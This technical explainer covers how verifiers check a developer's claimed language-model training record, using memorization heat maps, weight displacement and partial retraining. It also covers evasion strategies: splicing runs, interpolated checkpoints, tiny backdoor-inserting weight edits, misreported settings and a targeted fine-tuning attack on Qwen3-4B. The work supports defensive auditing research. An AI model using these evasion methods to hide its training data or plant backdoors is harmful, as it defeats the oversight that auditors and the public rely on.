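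This test would need a large sample. If the losses on individual texts typically differ from their average by 0.5, the verifier needs about 20,000 texts from each group for a lead of 0.02 to reach four standard errors. A small sample is also riskier than in the order test, where an unclear result only leaves the claim unproven. In this test, the verifier would treat the absence of a lead as evidence of fraud, and with too few texts an honest trainer's model could appear to have no lead. The verifier can reduce this risk by testing several checkpoints after the suspected join, since all of them should lack the memory if the join is real.

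### The GPT-2 simulation and the jump in the weights

Choi and colleagues simulated a spliced record that switches from one GPT-2 run to another after checkpoint 9, with a committed data order on each side of the join. For clarity, they computed the heat map from all the data. The model's memory of the first nine segments ended abruptly at the join. The cutoff also appeared in a line plot of each segment's average score over time.

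The weights gave the join away as well. Weight displacement is the distance between two consecutive checkpoints:

‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ = √(sum of the squared changes of all the weights)

The displacement jumped to about 400 at the join, judging by the scale of the published plot. In the paper's experiments on undisclosed data, it stayed below roughly 150 for the GPT-2 segments, even when Choi and colleagues had added data to them.

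The jump is this large because separate training runs end far apart in the space of possible weights. With 124 million dimensions, two unrelated sets of weights are nearly at right angles, so if each has length ℓ, they are about 1.4ℓ apart by the Pythagorean theorem. This is only a rough estimate because real networks are not completely unrelated, but a single training segment normally moves the weights much less.

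Jia and colleagues had recommended retraining the segments with the largest displacements for a similar reason. Honest updates tend to be small because large ones risk overshooting, but a forger may need a sudden jump to reach the weights they want. Choi and colleagues have the verifier compare each segment's displacement with those of nearby segments and retrain any segment that stands out, though they leave the threshold to future work. In the GPT-2 example, retraining segment 10 should end fairly close to W₉ and far from the reported W₁₀.

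Measuring displacement requires no data and very little computation, so a verifier would normally do it first. The cutoff is a second, independent sign that the verifier can check without the hardware and settings that retraining requires. It also addresses the suspicion more directly, because a large displacement can have an honest cause, such as a sudden change in the learning rate.

The protocol also requires the held-out loss to change smoothly from one checkpoint to the next. This check is weak against splicing. The trainer can secretly train run B for any length of time, and so can often join the two runs at a point where their losses match.

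### When the cutoff is hard to see

The cutoff disappears if both runs used the same early data. Suppose run B trained on segments 1 and 2 together with the pages on explosives. W₃ has then memorized both segments, and the heat map looks like one from an unspliced run. The weight jump may still reveal the splice, since even a repeat of the same run can end with weights far from the original's. But Jia and colleagues observed this over 200 passes through the data, and the weights of two language model runs may stay closer together in a single pass.

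The same problem can arise when training takes several passes over the data. If the join falls in the second pass, run B may have trained on all of the reported data during its own first pass. The verifier then has to look for differences in memorization caused by how recently the model saw each segment, which are smaller than the difference between seen and unseen data.

A very early join is hard to detect through memorization because the model has memorized little before it. If the trainer switches runs after W₁, only segment 1 can show the cutoff, and in GPT-2 memorization was least clear at the first checkpoint. If the trainer switches right after W₀, there is no earlier segment to test. This version also takes the trainer the least compute, because run A consists only of the starting weights. A model with a long secret training history would probably predict held-out text too well for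 a first checkpoint, but the trainer could choose a history that avoids this. A verifier could detect such a join by always retraining the first segment, which in the GPT-2 example would take one eighteenth of the compute of the whole run.

A small model such as the 70M Pythia forgets each segment almost at once, so a genuine record can look as if it had a cutoff everywhere. In larger models, the verifier may still have to rely on the last few segments before the join, because the memory of older ones has already faded. Saving checkpoints less often makes this worse, since more forgetting happens between them.

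A verifier who follows only the core protocol of Choi and colleagues would not see the cutoff, because for each segment that protocol measures the losses only at the checkpoints before and after it. The verifier may extend this to 2β nearby checkpoints, from Wᵢ₋ᵦ to Wᵢ₊ᵦ₋₁, as a sanity check or to look for splicing, but Choi and colleagues leave this step optional and exclude it from their estimate of the compute needed for verification.

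With β = 5, the verifier computes losses at ten checkpoints per segment instead of two, which roughly triples the total number of loss calculations. Even then, for a join after W₉, only the windows for segments 6 to 9 reach W₁₀. Testing earlier segments only at checkpoints where the weights jump would require less computation, but a trainer can hide the jump with interpolated checkpoints.

### Hiding the jump with interpolated checkpoints

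To connect checkpoint A from one run with checkpoint B from another, the trainer can compute

W(a) = (1 − a) A + a B

for several values of a between 0 and 1. Every weight in W(a) is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in A and B. At a = 0.25, for example, a weight that is 2 in A and 6 in B becomes 3.

The trainer presents these averages as products of training. If A and B are 400 apart and an ordinary segment moves the weights by 50, seven evenly spaced averages divide the jump into eight steps of 50. Each step then passes the displacement check. The trainer must also report data for the segments between these checkpoints, but it does not have to train on that data.

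The held-out loss can look normal too. It changes continuously with a, so every value between the losses at A and B occurs somewhere on the line. The trainer can measure the loss at many values of a and keep the points that match a plausible training curve.

A standard approximation explains why the loss often has no bump in between. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, use it to explain why averaged models perform well. Near an optimum, they treat the loss as a quadratic function of the weights. For two checkpoints, this gives

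loss at W(a) ≈ (1 − a) L(A) + a L(B) − a(1 − a) C

where C = ½ (B − A)ᵀ H (B − A), and the matrix H describes how the loss curves around the optimum. C is positive if the loss curves upward in every direction, so the average does at least as well as a straight line between the two losses would suggest. If L(A) is 3.30, L(B) is 3.10 and C is 0.08, the loss halfway between them is 3.20 − 0.02 = 3.18.

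The approximation requires A and B to lie near the same optimum, which is doubtful for two independent runs. The hidden units may be arranged differently in the two runs, so averaging them unit by unit could disrupt what both networks learned, and the loss might rise steeply in the middle of the line between A and B. In principle, the trainer could rearrange run B's hidden units to match run A's before averaging, and release the rearranged version of B as the final model.

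### Why interpolated checkpoints lack a diagonal

Averaging makes the weights and the held-out loss change smoothly, but it does not make any checkpoint newly memorize the data it supposedly just trained on. Choi and colleagues say the checkpoints fail the memorization test because no training took place. A simplified calculation shows what the heat map should look like.

Suppose the trainer interpolates between checkpoints 67 and 80 of a run. Segment 70 has an average score of 0.00 at W₆₇ and 0.02 at W₈₀. In the honest run, its score would have peaked at perhaps 0.05 at W₇₀ and then faded to 0.02. If the score changes roughly in proportion to the interpolation weight a, and the interpolated checkpoints are evenly spaced, the score at the interpolated W₇₀ is about 3/13 × 0.02, or 0.005, and it keeps rising until W₈₀. Row 70 therefore peaks at column 80, as do the other interpolated rows.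 If the endpoint had not been trained on these segments, the rows would have no real peak.

Choi and colleagues tested interpolation on two models, using 1% of the data each time. They trained GPT-2 up to checkpoint 5 and then interpolated to a final checkpoint. For the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, they replaced the checkpoints between 67 and 80 with averages of those two. In both cases, they chose the averages so that the held-out loss matched the original run's. Pythia's loss varied by only about 0.03 over this range, so a check for sudden changes was unlikely to reveal the interpolation anyway. The heat maps nevertheless showed no diagonal for the interpolated checkpoints.

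The Pythia experiment was a hard test for the verifier because W₈₀ came from a run that had trained on the reported data, so it showed some memorization of every segment in question. A checkpoint trained on other data would show even less. But the experiment was easy on the trainer, because it interpolated within a single run. It does not establish that someone could connect two independent runs without a bump in the loss. Choi and colleagues also do not report the weight displacements of the interpolated records. The trainer can choose only one number, a, for each checkpoint, and the value that gives a plausible loss may not give a plausible displacement.

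The row-by-row comparison in the heat map is more reliable here than the order test as published. Interpolation moves a GPT-2 checkpoint toward weights trained on segments 6 to 18 and away from weights trained more recently on segments 1 to 5. If this shift put all the early segments below the median, about 69% of the points in each later segment would lie above it. A verifier who compared segment 8 with a random sample of all the training data could mistake this for memorization of segment 8. Comparing it only with segments 9 to 18, which the model should not have been trained on yet, would avoid the mistake.

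A verifier can also check the weights directly, a test that Choi and colleagues do not mention. Interpolated checkpoints lie on a straight line, so the distances between successive checkpoints add up to exactly the direct distance from A to B. Real training follows a longer, winding path. This check takes little compute, but it would catch only a careless trainer, since adding a little noise to the weights would bend the line. A trainer could also try to restore the missing diagonal by briefly training each interpolated checkpoint on its reported segment, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint.

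### Honest averages

Averaging checkpoints is also a normal way to improve a model. *WSM* (2025) distinguishes two uses: merging independently trained models to combine their abilities, and merging checkpoints from a single run to smooth out training noise. It studies the second as a replacement for lowering the learning rate at the end of training, and notes that developers already apply such techniques at industrial scale.

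The simplest version gives equal weight to the latest n checkpoints, saved τ steps apart:

W_avg = (W_t + W_{t−τ} + … + W_{t−(n−1)τ}) / n

*Extra-Merge* (2026) uses this as the standard baseline for comparing merging methods. Li and colleagues at ByteDance used ten checkpoints in most of their experiments, which included models with more than 100 billion weights. One model with 100 billion weights, of which 10 billion are active at a time, improved from 54.3 to 61.6 points on HumanEval, a programming test. The best spacing between checkpoints grew with model size, from about 4 billion tokens to about 80 billion.

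Some developers release an average of several checkpoints as their finished model. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the A.X K2 base model is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, which were about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with larger weights for more recent ones. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares several merges but uses a single checkpoint for its main evaluation and as the starting point for the next training stage.

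An undeclared average would look suspicious in a memorization test. To see why, suppose an honest recipe trainer averages W₂, W₃ and W₄ equally. The result equals

W₂ + ⅔ (W₃ − W₂) + ⅓ (W₄ − W₃)

It contains only a third of the change that segment 4 made to the weights, but two thirds of the change from segment 3. In an equal average of ten checkpoints, the newest change has a weight of one tenth, the one before it two tenths, and so on. *QAM* (2026) cites a recent derivation of this kind of correspondence between checkpoint averages and weighted sums of updates. This correspondence helps explain why averaging can replace a falling learning rate, since both reduce the influence of the most recent data.

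The model's memorization of the newest segment should therefore be weaker than normal, and a verifier could conclude that the trainer had skipped part of it. If every reported checkpoint were such an average, the peaks in the heat map could appear a column or more too late. Choi and colleagues did not test honest averages, so the strength of these effects is unknown. Honest averaging is unlikely to produce a cutoff, though, because an average of checkpoints from one run should still show memorization of the earlier segments. A cutoff is therefore more specific evidence of splicing than a missing diagonal is.

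Averaging in the middle of a run can cause further false alarms. Li and colleagues deliberately destabilized the training of a model with 3.3 billion weights by using a very high learning rate. After the loss shot up, they averaged three checkpoints from before the collapse and resumed from the result, and training continued past the point of failure. Suppose the recipe trainer did the same after a collapse during segment 4, using W₁, W₂ and W₃. The new W₄ would come from their average rather than from W₃, so a verifier who retrained segment 4 from W₃ would probably get weights different from W₄ and might suspect fraud.

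### Declaring an average in the record

These false alarms are avoidable if the training record treats averaging as a separate step, with its own entry. The entry would need to state:

- which checkpoints the trainer averaged, and where each one appears in the record
- the weight of each checkpoint, and any parts of the model that the trainer left out of the average
- whether training resumed from the average, and if so, with what optimizer state and at what point in the data order
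- which stretches of training the trainer discarded, for example after a collapse, and whether it repeated their data.

The verifier can then recompute the average, which should match the reported one except for small rounding differences. The memorization tests apply to the original checkpoints, so the trainer has to keep them. A.X K2's six checkpoints were only 25 training steps apart, so a record with one checkpoint every 1,000 steps would not contain them. Public descriptions are often less detailed than A.X K2's. Li and colleagues point out that the reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 mention merging but do not disclose how the developers did it.

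If a trainer could declare any average it liked, it could evade the tests by merging its reported run with a secret one and calling the result routine smoothing. The verifier should accept an average only if every checkpoint in it has its own verified record. Checkpoints from the same run already have one in the main record. For models from elsewhere, a precedent is what Jia and colleagues call a chain of trust, in which a trainer that starts from existing weights must supply a proof for those weights, and that proof may depend on an earlier one.

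In their analysis, the probability that the whole chain passes is the product of the probabilities that each part passes. If the same rule holds for merged models, and an honest record passes 95% of the time, a model merged from three independently trained ones passes all three checks only about 86% of the time. A verifier who accepts such merges needs a lower false-alarm rate for each record, or a second round of checks before rejecting one.

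## What the tests miss when the trainer adapts

Suppose the trainer of the recipe model uses recipes 201 to 300 in segment 3, as reported, but also trains on fifty unreported pages about explosives. W₃ then shows all the expected signs of recent training on the recipes, because the model did train on them. The verifier does not have the pages on explosives, so it cannot measure how well W₃ has memorized them. Choi and colleagues say that memorization analysis cannot detect such additions.

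In a training record, the trainer claims to have used all of the reported data and nothing else. Memorization of the reported data supports only the first part of that claim. To refute the second part, the verifier would have to find a text outside the record that the model has memorized. If the verifier suspects that the trainer used a particular collection of manuals, it can measure their memorization deltas at every checkpoint, and a clear peak would be strong evidence against the trainer. If there is no peak, the trainer could still have used other unreported texts.

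This is a serious limitation because most of the lies an auditor worries about understate what went into the model. The verifier has to rely mainly on weight displacement and retraining to detect them.

### Adding data to a GPT-2 segment

Choi and colleagues tested undisclosed data by adding unreported data to one segment of GPT-2's training (the 1st, 10th or 18th). In one version, they added 50% more data (about 246 million tokens) from OpenWebText, the source of the reported data. In the other, they added 5% (about 25 million tokens) from the GitHub part of the Pile, which is mostly computer code. They used four random seeds and compared the results with honest training.

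The heat map, computed from 1% of the data, looked normal even with 50% more text. But both kinds of addition caused a visible spike in weight displacement. Retraining exposed them too, because training on the reported data alone led to different weights. Choi and colleagues measured the difference as

reproduction error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

where Wᵢ is the reported checkpoint and Ŵᵢ the retrained one. If both are 50 away from the previous checkpoint and 10 away from each other, the error is 0.2. Hardware noise gives honest segments some error as well, so the verifier looks for values clearly above theirs.

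So little code was enough to cause a spike probably because of its content. Code is unlike web text, so learning it moves the weights in directions that more web text would not. The amount of GitHub data alone should have had little effect. Assuming that extra data means extra training steps, a rough estimate is that 5% more steps should increase the displacement by only about 2% if the weights wander randomly and 5% if they move in a straight line. For 50% more steps, the increases should be 22% and 50%.

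By the same estimate, 5% more web text might not stand out at all, but Choi and colleagues did not test this case. In their July 2023 preprint, they wrote that retraining can detect even small additions, whether from the same source or a different one. They dropped this statement from the conference version and wrote only that a significant addition, or one from a different source, causes a larger displacement.

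### Additions that remain invisible

To recognize a spike, the verifier needs to know how far an honest segment would have moved the weights. The protocol estimates this from neighboring segments, so if the trainer adds data to every segment, all the displacements rise together and none stands out. Choi and colleagues therefore have the verifier also retrain some randomly chosen segments to get an independent baseline. Each retrained segment should reveal the added data.

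The trainer could also replace some of a segment's reported data with an equal amount of other data. The number of examples would then be correct, and the displacement might look normal. The skipped-data bound is meant to catch this, but it is weak against small replacements. In the earlier example, where an honest segment has a bound of 0.10, replacing 2% of the data raises it only to about 0.12. In a GPT-2 segment, 2% is nearly 10 million tokens.

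| What the trainer does | Memorization tests | Weight displacement | Retraining the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 50% more web text to one segment | No visible change | Spike | Larger error |
| Adds 5% GitHub data to one segment | No visible change | Spike | Larger error |
| Adds data to every segment | No change expected | No segment stands out | Should reveal it in any segment |
| Exchanges reported data for other data | Skipped-data bound rises with the share exchanged | May look normal | Should reveal a large exchange |
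| Adds a modest amount to a few segments | No change expected | May be lost in normal variation | Possible only if the verifier picks one of them |

Only the first two rows are based on experiments. The others are based on reasoning by Choi and colleagues, who acknowledge that their defenses would not detect the case in the last row.

A "modest amount" can still be a lot of text, since a book of 100,000 tokens is only 0.02% of a GPT-2 segment. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors, although they list both as things an auditor might want to find.

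A verifier could also look for the general effect of undisclosed data. If the trainer secretly trained the model on GitHub code in segment 10, the model's loss on unseen code should fall unusually fast at that checkpoint. Choi and colleagues did not try this. It would require test texts for every kind of material the verifier cares about, and it would not help detect additions that resemble the reported data.

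Cryptographic records address the problem more directly. Liu and Sharma propose a log that lets a verifier query whether training included a particular item. They claim that it protects against undeclared data even if the verifier can access only the final model. The verifier must still name the item in each query, such as a test question that should have been kept out of the training data.

### Repairing interpolated checkpoints

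Choi and colleagues concede in a footnote to the preprint that a trainer could restore the diagonal missing from interpolated checkpoints by training each of them on its reported segment. They argue that this would add a large weight displacement, which might be noticeable. They did not test this argument, and the conference version omits the footnote.

The earlier example of a join, with seven averages dividing a jump of 400 into steps of 50, shows how the argument works. Suppose that training each average on its segment moves it by another 50, in a direction unrelated to the line and to the movements of its neighbors. Since unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, the distance between two neighboring checkpoints is

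√(50² + 50² + 50²) ≈ 87

instead of 50. But the directions may be related. If training moves all the averages partly in the same direction, that part of the movement does not increase the distance between neighbors. A peak in the heat map may also require less training than a whole segment. How conspicuous the extra displacement would be is therefore an open question.

Retraining should still detect the repair, because the trainer repaired each checkpoint separately and the reported Wᵢ does not build on the training that went into the reported Wᵢ₋₁. A verifier who starts from Wᵢ₋₁ and trains on segment i would end about √(50² + 50²) ≈ 71 away from Wᵢ. This gap would be about as large as the movement, giving a reproduction error of about 1.

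The heat map should also look wrong away from the diagonal. A repaired W₇₁ would lack the memory of segment 70 that the trainer gave only to W₇₀, so row 70 would peak at the right checkpoint and then drop abruptly instead of fading. A verifier who checks only the diagonal would miss this drop. The drop would be smaller if the run at the end of the interpolation had trained on segment 70, because some memory of it would remain.

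Fully training every interpolated checkpoint would take as much computation as training those segments honestly, but a trainer with forbidden data to hide might still do it.

### Weight edits, false settings and combined attacks

Choi and colleagues name several other gaps that they did not study experimentally, including a small direct change to the weights, which a trainer could use to insert a backdoor. If an honest segment moves the weights by 50 and the trainer adds a change of length 1 at a right angle, the total displacement rises only to √(50² + 1²), or about 50.01. If the edit affects only rare inputs, the memorization scores will also hardly change, because they are averages over many ordinary texts. Even a verifier who retrains the segment has to tolerate some hardware noise, so an edit smaller than the tolerance will pass.

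A trainer could also misreport settings such as the learning rate. The displacement in a segment depends on this rate, so temporarily training at a lower rate than reported could shrink a suspicious movement to a normal size. Choi and colleagues found that memorization weakened near the end of training, as the learning rate shrank, so the lower rate might also make the diagonal fainter and raise the skipped-data bound, which could expose the change. Retraining at the reported rate should also give weights that differ from the trainer's checkpoint. Choi and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could misreport the rate this way without making the model worse.

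They also warn that a combination of attacks might get past defenses that would catch each attack on its own. One reason is that several checks take their baseline from the trainer's own record. The displacement check compares a segment with its neighbors, and the skipped-data bound relies on a held-out set that the trainer could have trained on. A trainer who manipulates the baseline as well as the segment can make both look normal. Retraining is less vulnerable because the verifier produces its own baseline.

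### A targeted attack on Qwen3-4B

*OVIG* tests a memorization check against a trainer that knows the check and adapts to it. The scheme is designed for a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model. In the experiment, the trainer uses all of the client's data but also tries to change the model's answers to certain inputs. It modifies each training step as follows:

update gradient = normal gradient + strength × target gradient

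The target gradient comes from examples that contain the wrong answer the trainer wants. The strength ranges from 0, which is honest training, to 1. For each verification method, the researchers searched for the greatest strength that would still pass.

To choose 100 targets for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, they first trained it honestly for 100 steps and tested it on 10,000 examples it had not trained on. From the examples it answered correctly, they selected the 100 with the smallest margin between the first and second choices. The margin is the difference between the two choices' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose "salt" scores 0.1 higher than "sugar" after "add a pinch of". If the attack raises the score of "sugar" by more than 0.1 relative to "salt", the answer flips. The researchers then started again from the initial model,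 applied the attack for 100 steps and counted how many answers flipped.

| Check the trainer had to pass | Greatest strength, by order of magnitude | Average increase in the target's logit | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit below 1 | 0.618 | 86% |
| Memorization | 1 | 0.290 | 86% |
| Comparison with six honestly trained copies | 0.1 | 0.010 | 64% |
| Replay, comparing weights | 0.0001 | 0.00013 | 0% |
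| Replay, comparing gradients | 0.000001 | 0.0000015 | 0% |

The attack succeeded as often with the memorization check as without it. The check cut the average logit increase by more than half, but the smaller increase was still enough to flip the same share of answers.

The success rates depend heavily on the choice of targets, because the model was already close to giving the wrong answer in each case. Some of the published numbers also seem inconsistent. The median ratios of logit increase to margin suggest a typical margin of roughly 0.25, yet an average increase of only 0.010 supposedly flipped 64% of the answers in the comparison with honest copies. This inconsistency is too small to explain the difference between the memorization check and gradient replay, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

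Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the manipulation. In a separate experiment with longer runs, the researchers' attacks on ten targets in Qwen3-4B and ten in ResNet-152, an image classifier, all succeeded. ResNet-152's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%, and its loss rose from 0.203 to 0.204. Choi and colleagues' protocol includes a check for sudden changes in held-out loss, but it would probably miss a difference this small.

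### Why replay caught the attack

In gradient replay, the trainer first commits to its checkpoints, and the verifiers then select intervals of training at random. For each selected interval, they:

1. Load the checkpoint at the start and repeat the reported training.
2. Compute the gradient on the same batch of data at their own endpoint and at the reported one.
3. Calculate the absolute and relative differences between the two gradients for each weight, or for a random sample of weights.
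4. Sort these differences and compare a series of percentiles with limits set in advance.
5. Reject the interval if any percentile exceeds its limit.

The researchers set the limits by repeating honest training on different types of GPU, then tripled them as a safety margin for the attack experiments. Even without this margin, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps in the main tests. With it, the highest false-alarm rate was 1.1%, when the researchers applied limits from one dataset to another. The scheme also detected every instance of several simpler deviations, such as training on only nine of the ten parts of each batch.

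The gradient is more sensitive than the distance between weights because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the loss. If the reported weights differ from the replayed ones by δ, the gradient differs by

∇L(W + δ) − ∇L(W) = H̄ δ

where the matrix H̄ describes the average curvature of the loss between the two points. When the change is in a direction where the loss curves steeply, the gradient changes a lot even if δ is short. Comparing many percentiles also prevents the trainer from hiding a large deviation in a few weights behind small deviations in the rest.

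The distance between weights was much less reliable over longer intervals. On Qwen3-4B, the attack never succeeded when the verifier compared weights after 1 or 5 steps, but it flipped 13% of the answers at 100 steps, 31% at 400 and 100% at 2,000. Honest repeats drift further apart over a longer interval, so the verifier has to tolerate a larger distance, which also lets the attacker move the weights further. With gradient replay, the attack's success rate was 0% at every interval tested.

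This matters for the protocol of Choi and colleagues, which also judges retraining by the distance between weights, over segments of 1,000 steps in the GPT-2 run. Their reproduction error differs from the distance measure in this experiment, so the percentages do not apply to their protocol. But the experiment supports their warning about small changes to the weights.

### What the comparison leaves open

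The experiment's memorization check was only part of what Choi and colleagues proposed. An appendix to *OVIG* shows that it consisted of the skipped-data bound, calculated with cutoffs at 10% and 20%. The trainer passed if the highest bound in any segment stayed below a threshold taken from an honest run. The check did not include an order test, a comparison of weight displacements or retraining. *OVIG* says that its experiment compared types of evidence and did not reproduce each full system.

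The trainer also used all of the declared data and added a manipulation, so there were no grounds for a skipped-data test to reject the run. The result confirms that evidence of memorization cannot rule out additional influences on the weights, but it does not show that the skipped-data bound fails for skipped data.

The setting was also unfavorable to memorization tests. Segments were 10 steps long, compared with 1,000 in Choi and colleagues' main experiments. Such short segments contain few examples, which makes the bound noisy, and a threshold based on the highest value in a noisy honest run can be loose. The model was being fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch, and Choi and colleagues' tests did not cover fine-tuning.

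The full protocol might have done better, because at a strength near 1 the target gradient could have noticeably increased the weight displacement. But the trainer manipulated all 100 steps, so any one segment may not have stood out from its neighbors. In that case, the verifier would have had to rely on the segments it randomly chose to retrain.

Choi and colleagues describe their methods as "not provably robust" and as an "opening proposal" for others to attack and improve, and they never claimed that memorization tests were sufficient on their own. In their protocol, the verifier screens segments with these tests to help decide which ones to retrain. With a 1% sample, the new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

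This answers the objection only in part. A screen helps when dishonest segments look suspicious, but a trainer who adds something to otherwise honest training can leave all the memorization results normal. The verifier then has no reason from the screen to retrain the manipulated segments, and will find them only if it selects them at random or another check flags them.

### Splicing against an adaptive trainer

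Other recent work reveals little about how well memorization tests would work against a trainer who adapts. In an experiment on random retraining, *SciCheck* uses a forger who reports the same checkpoint at the start and end of each fabricated segment. The weight displacement is then exactly zero, which a verifier could notice without retraining. A record spliced from two real runs would be much more plausible.

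*PoLO* (2025) replaces retraining with a chain of watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights. Each checkpoint must contain a mark derived from the previous one. The paper argues that checkpoint interpolation and similar attacks do not apply because the verifier does not retrace the training, but it presents this as a consequence of the design rather than an experimental result. The scheme uses no evidence about the dataset, so it would not establish which data the trainer used.

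The comparison on Qwen3-4B did not include splicing either, and no published evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to test the memorization cutoff against a trainer who tries to hide it. The direct evidence is still the GPT-2 simulation by Choi and colleagues, in which the splice was undisguised.

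## Combining memorization tests with partial retraining

Memorization tests cannot detect undisclosed data, and retraining every segment would take as much compute as the original run. Choi and colleagues therefore outline a protocol that combines the two. The verifier runs low-compute tests on the whole record, then retrains the segments that look suspicious and a few others chosen at random.

### The protocol step by step

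The trainer hands over its training record and the final weights W\*. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

1. Check that the last checkpoint in the record is W\*.
2. Hash the dataset to compute the seed, which determines the data order and the held-out set.
3. Check that the starting weights W₀ are the ones the seed produces, and reject the record if they are not.
4. Run four checks on every segment:
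   - Does the segment pass the order test?
   - Is the skipped-data bound below an acceptable limit?
   - Does the held-out loss change smoothly at this checkpoint?
   - Is the weight displacement similar to that of nearby segments?
5. List the segments that fail any of these checks, and add some randomly chosen ones.
6. Retrain every segment on the list and compare the result with the reported checkpoint.

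The first three steps are exact calculations, so an honest trainer that followed the rules will pass them. The checks in step 4 are statistical, and an honestly trained segment can fail them because of a low learning rate or an unlucky sample. Failing step 4 therefore normally leads to retraining rather than immediate rejection.

Suppose the recipe trainer computed the seed from 400 harmless recipes, then secretly added 50 pages about explosives during segment 3. The record passes the first three steps and probably the order test too. The verifier will retrain segment 3 only if that segment's weight displacement stands out or the random choice includes it.

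If retraining gives a different result from the reported checkpoint, Choi and colleagues treat this as significant evidence of a false record, but suggest investigating further. The verifier can retrain the same segment several more times to see how much the results vary. If the retrained results are close together and the reported checkpoint is far from them, hardware noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

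### Setting the tolerance for retraining

The reproduction error from the previous section is the distance between the retrained and reported checkpoints, divided by the average distance the two moved from the previous checkpoint. It is 0 for an exact match and at most 2. It reaches 2 if the reported weights did not move while the retrained ones did.

Dividing by the movement allows the verifier to use one tolerance for the whole run. A gap of 5 is small in a segment that moves the weights by 100 (an error of 0.05), but large in one that moves them by 10 (an error of 0.5). Choi and colleagues call a segment reproducible if

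Pr(reproduction error < ε) > 1 − δ

where the probability is over hardware noise. The tolerance ε is the largest error the verifier accepts, and δ limits how often an honest segment exceeds it. A small ε catches subtler changes but rejects more honest segments, while a large one gives a dishonest trainer more room.

*SciCheck* shows that retraining can reject honest runs and accept forged segments. Its verifier trains a reference model, retrains some segments of that run, and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it observes. For a small image classifier, whose results varied between repetitions on a GPU, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. Retraining wrongly rejected about 3% of the honest runs. It also accepted one segment in which the forger had carried out only 35 of the 50 reported steps. On a scale where a completely fabricated segment scores 1, that segment's error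 was 0.58, which was below the tolerance of 0.65.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of segments retrained. If each honest segment independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the tolerance, a verifier who retrains ten segments will see at least one false alarm in about 10% of honest records. With 29 segments, this rises to about 25%. Repeating the retraining helps if random noise caused the alarm, but not if the verifier's hardware consistently gives slightly different results from the trainer's.

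### What verification costs

For each segment, the verifier computes losses on four samples, each 1% as large as the segment:

- the segment's own data at the previous checkpoint
- the same data at the current checkpoint
- held-out data at the current checkpoint
- data from all over the training run at the current checkpoint.

The verifier already computed the held-out losses at the previous checkpoint when it checked the previous segment. Choi and colleagues advise using the same held-out sample throughout, which also makes the comparison between checkpoints less noisy.

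Computing a loss requires only a forward pass through the model. Training also requires a backward pass to compute the gradient, which takes about twice as long. A loss therefore costs about a third as much as training on the same text, and the total is

4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3% of the original training

In the GPT-2 run, each sample contains about 4.9 million tokens. Over 18 segments, the verifier computes losses on about 350 million tokens, which takes as much computation as training on 118 million of the run's 8.8 billion tokens.

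This figure is for an order test that uses losses from only the current checkpoint. Unless the verifier uses the same sample from the whole run at every checkpoint, the more sensitive version needs a fifth set of losses, which raises the figure to about 1.7%. The verifier must also hash the dataset once, although it can instead accept the trainer's hashes at first and check only those of the data points it uses.

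Retraining requires additional compute, which as a fraction of the training run's compute is the number of retrained segments divided by the total number of segments. The totals in the table include both this fraction and the 1.3% for the tests.

| Segments retrained | Total cost for the GPT-2 run (18 segments) | Total cost for a Pythia run (143 segments) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 2.0% |
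| 5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 57% | 8.3% |

Retraining a single GPT-2 segment takes about four times as much computation as all the memorization tests together, so the thresholds in step 4 strongly affect the total computation. If they wrongly flag one segment in ten, verifying an honest Pythia run requires retraining about 14 segments. Choi and colleagues say that the thresholds for held-out loss and weight displacement should depend on the retraining budget, but they don't specify how many random segments to add.

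### Why random retraining alone is weak

A verifier could skip the tests and retrain only random segments. If one of the 18 GPT-2 segments is false and the verifier retrains two, it has a one in nine chance of picking the false one. In general, if a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier draws k of them at random, then

probability that the record passes ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ

Each draw has a probability of 1 − s of landing on a genuine segment, and the record passes only if every draw does. Because the verifier does not draw the same segment twice, the probability of passing is slightly lower than it would be if the draws were independent.

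To have a 95% chance of catching a trainer who fabricated 10% of a long run, the verifier must retrain k segments, where 0.9ᵏ ≤ 0.05, which gives k = 29. For a Pythia run, that is a fifth of the original training. In the shorter GPT-2 run, a 95% chance of catching two false segments requires retraining 14 of the 18 segments.

*SciCheck* tested the formula on three kinds of small models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The forger trained honestly at first, then stopped and reported its last genuine checkpoint for all remaining segments. The verifier retrained ten segments of 50 steps each. The researchers tested 45 runs for each combination of model type and fabricated share.

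| Share fabricated | Highest pass rate expected from the formula | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% rate comes from the image classifier, where 22 of 45 records passed. In 21 of these, the ten draws missed every fabricated segment, which should have happened in only about 30% of runs. The record with the partly fabricated segment also passed, because the tolerance was too loose. The formula does not cover such cases because it assumes retraining always exposes a false segment.

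Random retraining is even less likely to catch a trainer who changes a single segment, for example to plant a backdoor. In *SciCheck*'s experiments, the chance of selecting that segment for retraining would have been between 1.5% and 12%.

The formula also requires that the trainer cannot predict the draws. *SciCheck* points out that if the draws are announced after each pass through the data, then once ten segments have been drawn, the trainer knows that the verifier will not check the rest of the run. *OVIG* avoids this by drawing the segments only after the trainer has committed to the whole run.

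Suppose two of the 18 GPT-2 segments are false and the verifier retrains two segments chosen at random. The record has a 78% chance of passing. Now suppose the verifier also runs the tests that need little compute, and they have an 80% chance of flagging each false segment, independently of whether they flag the other. They miss both 4% of the time, so the record's chance of passing falls to 0.04 × 0.78, or about 3%. If the trainer cheats in a way that none of the tests detect, the chance is still 78%.

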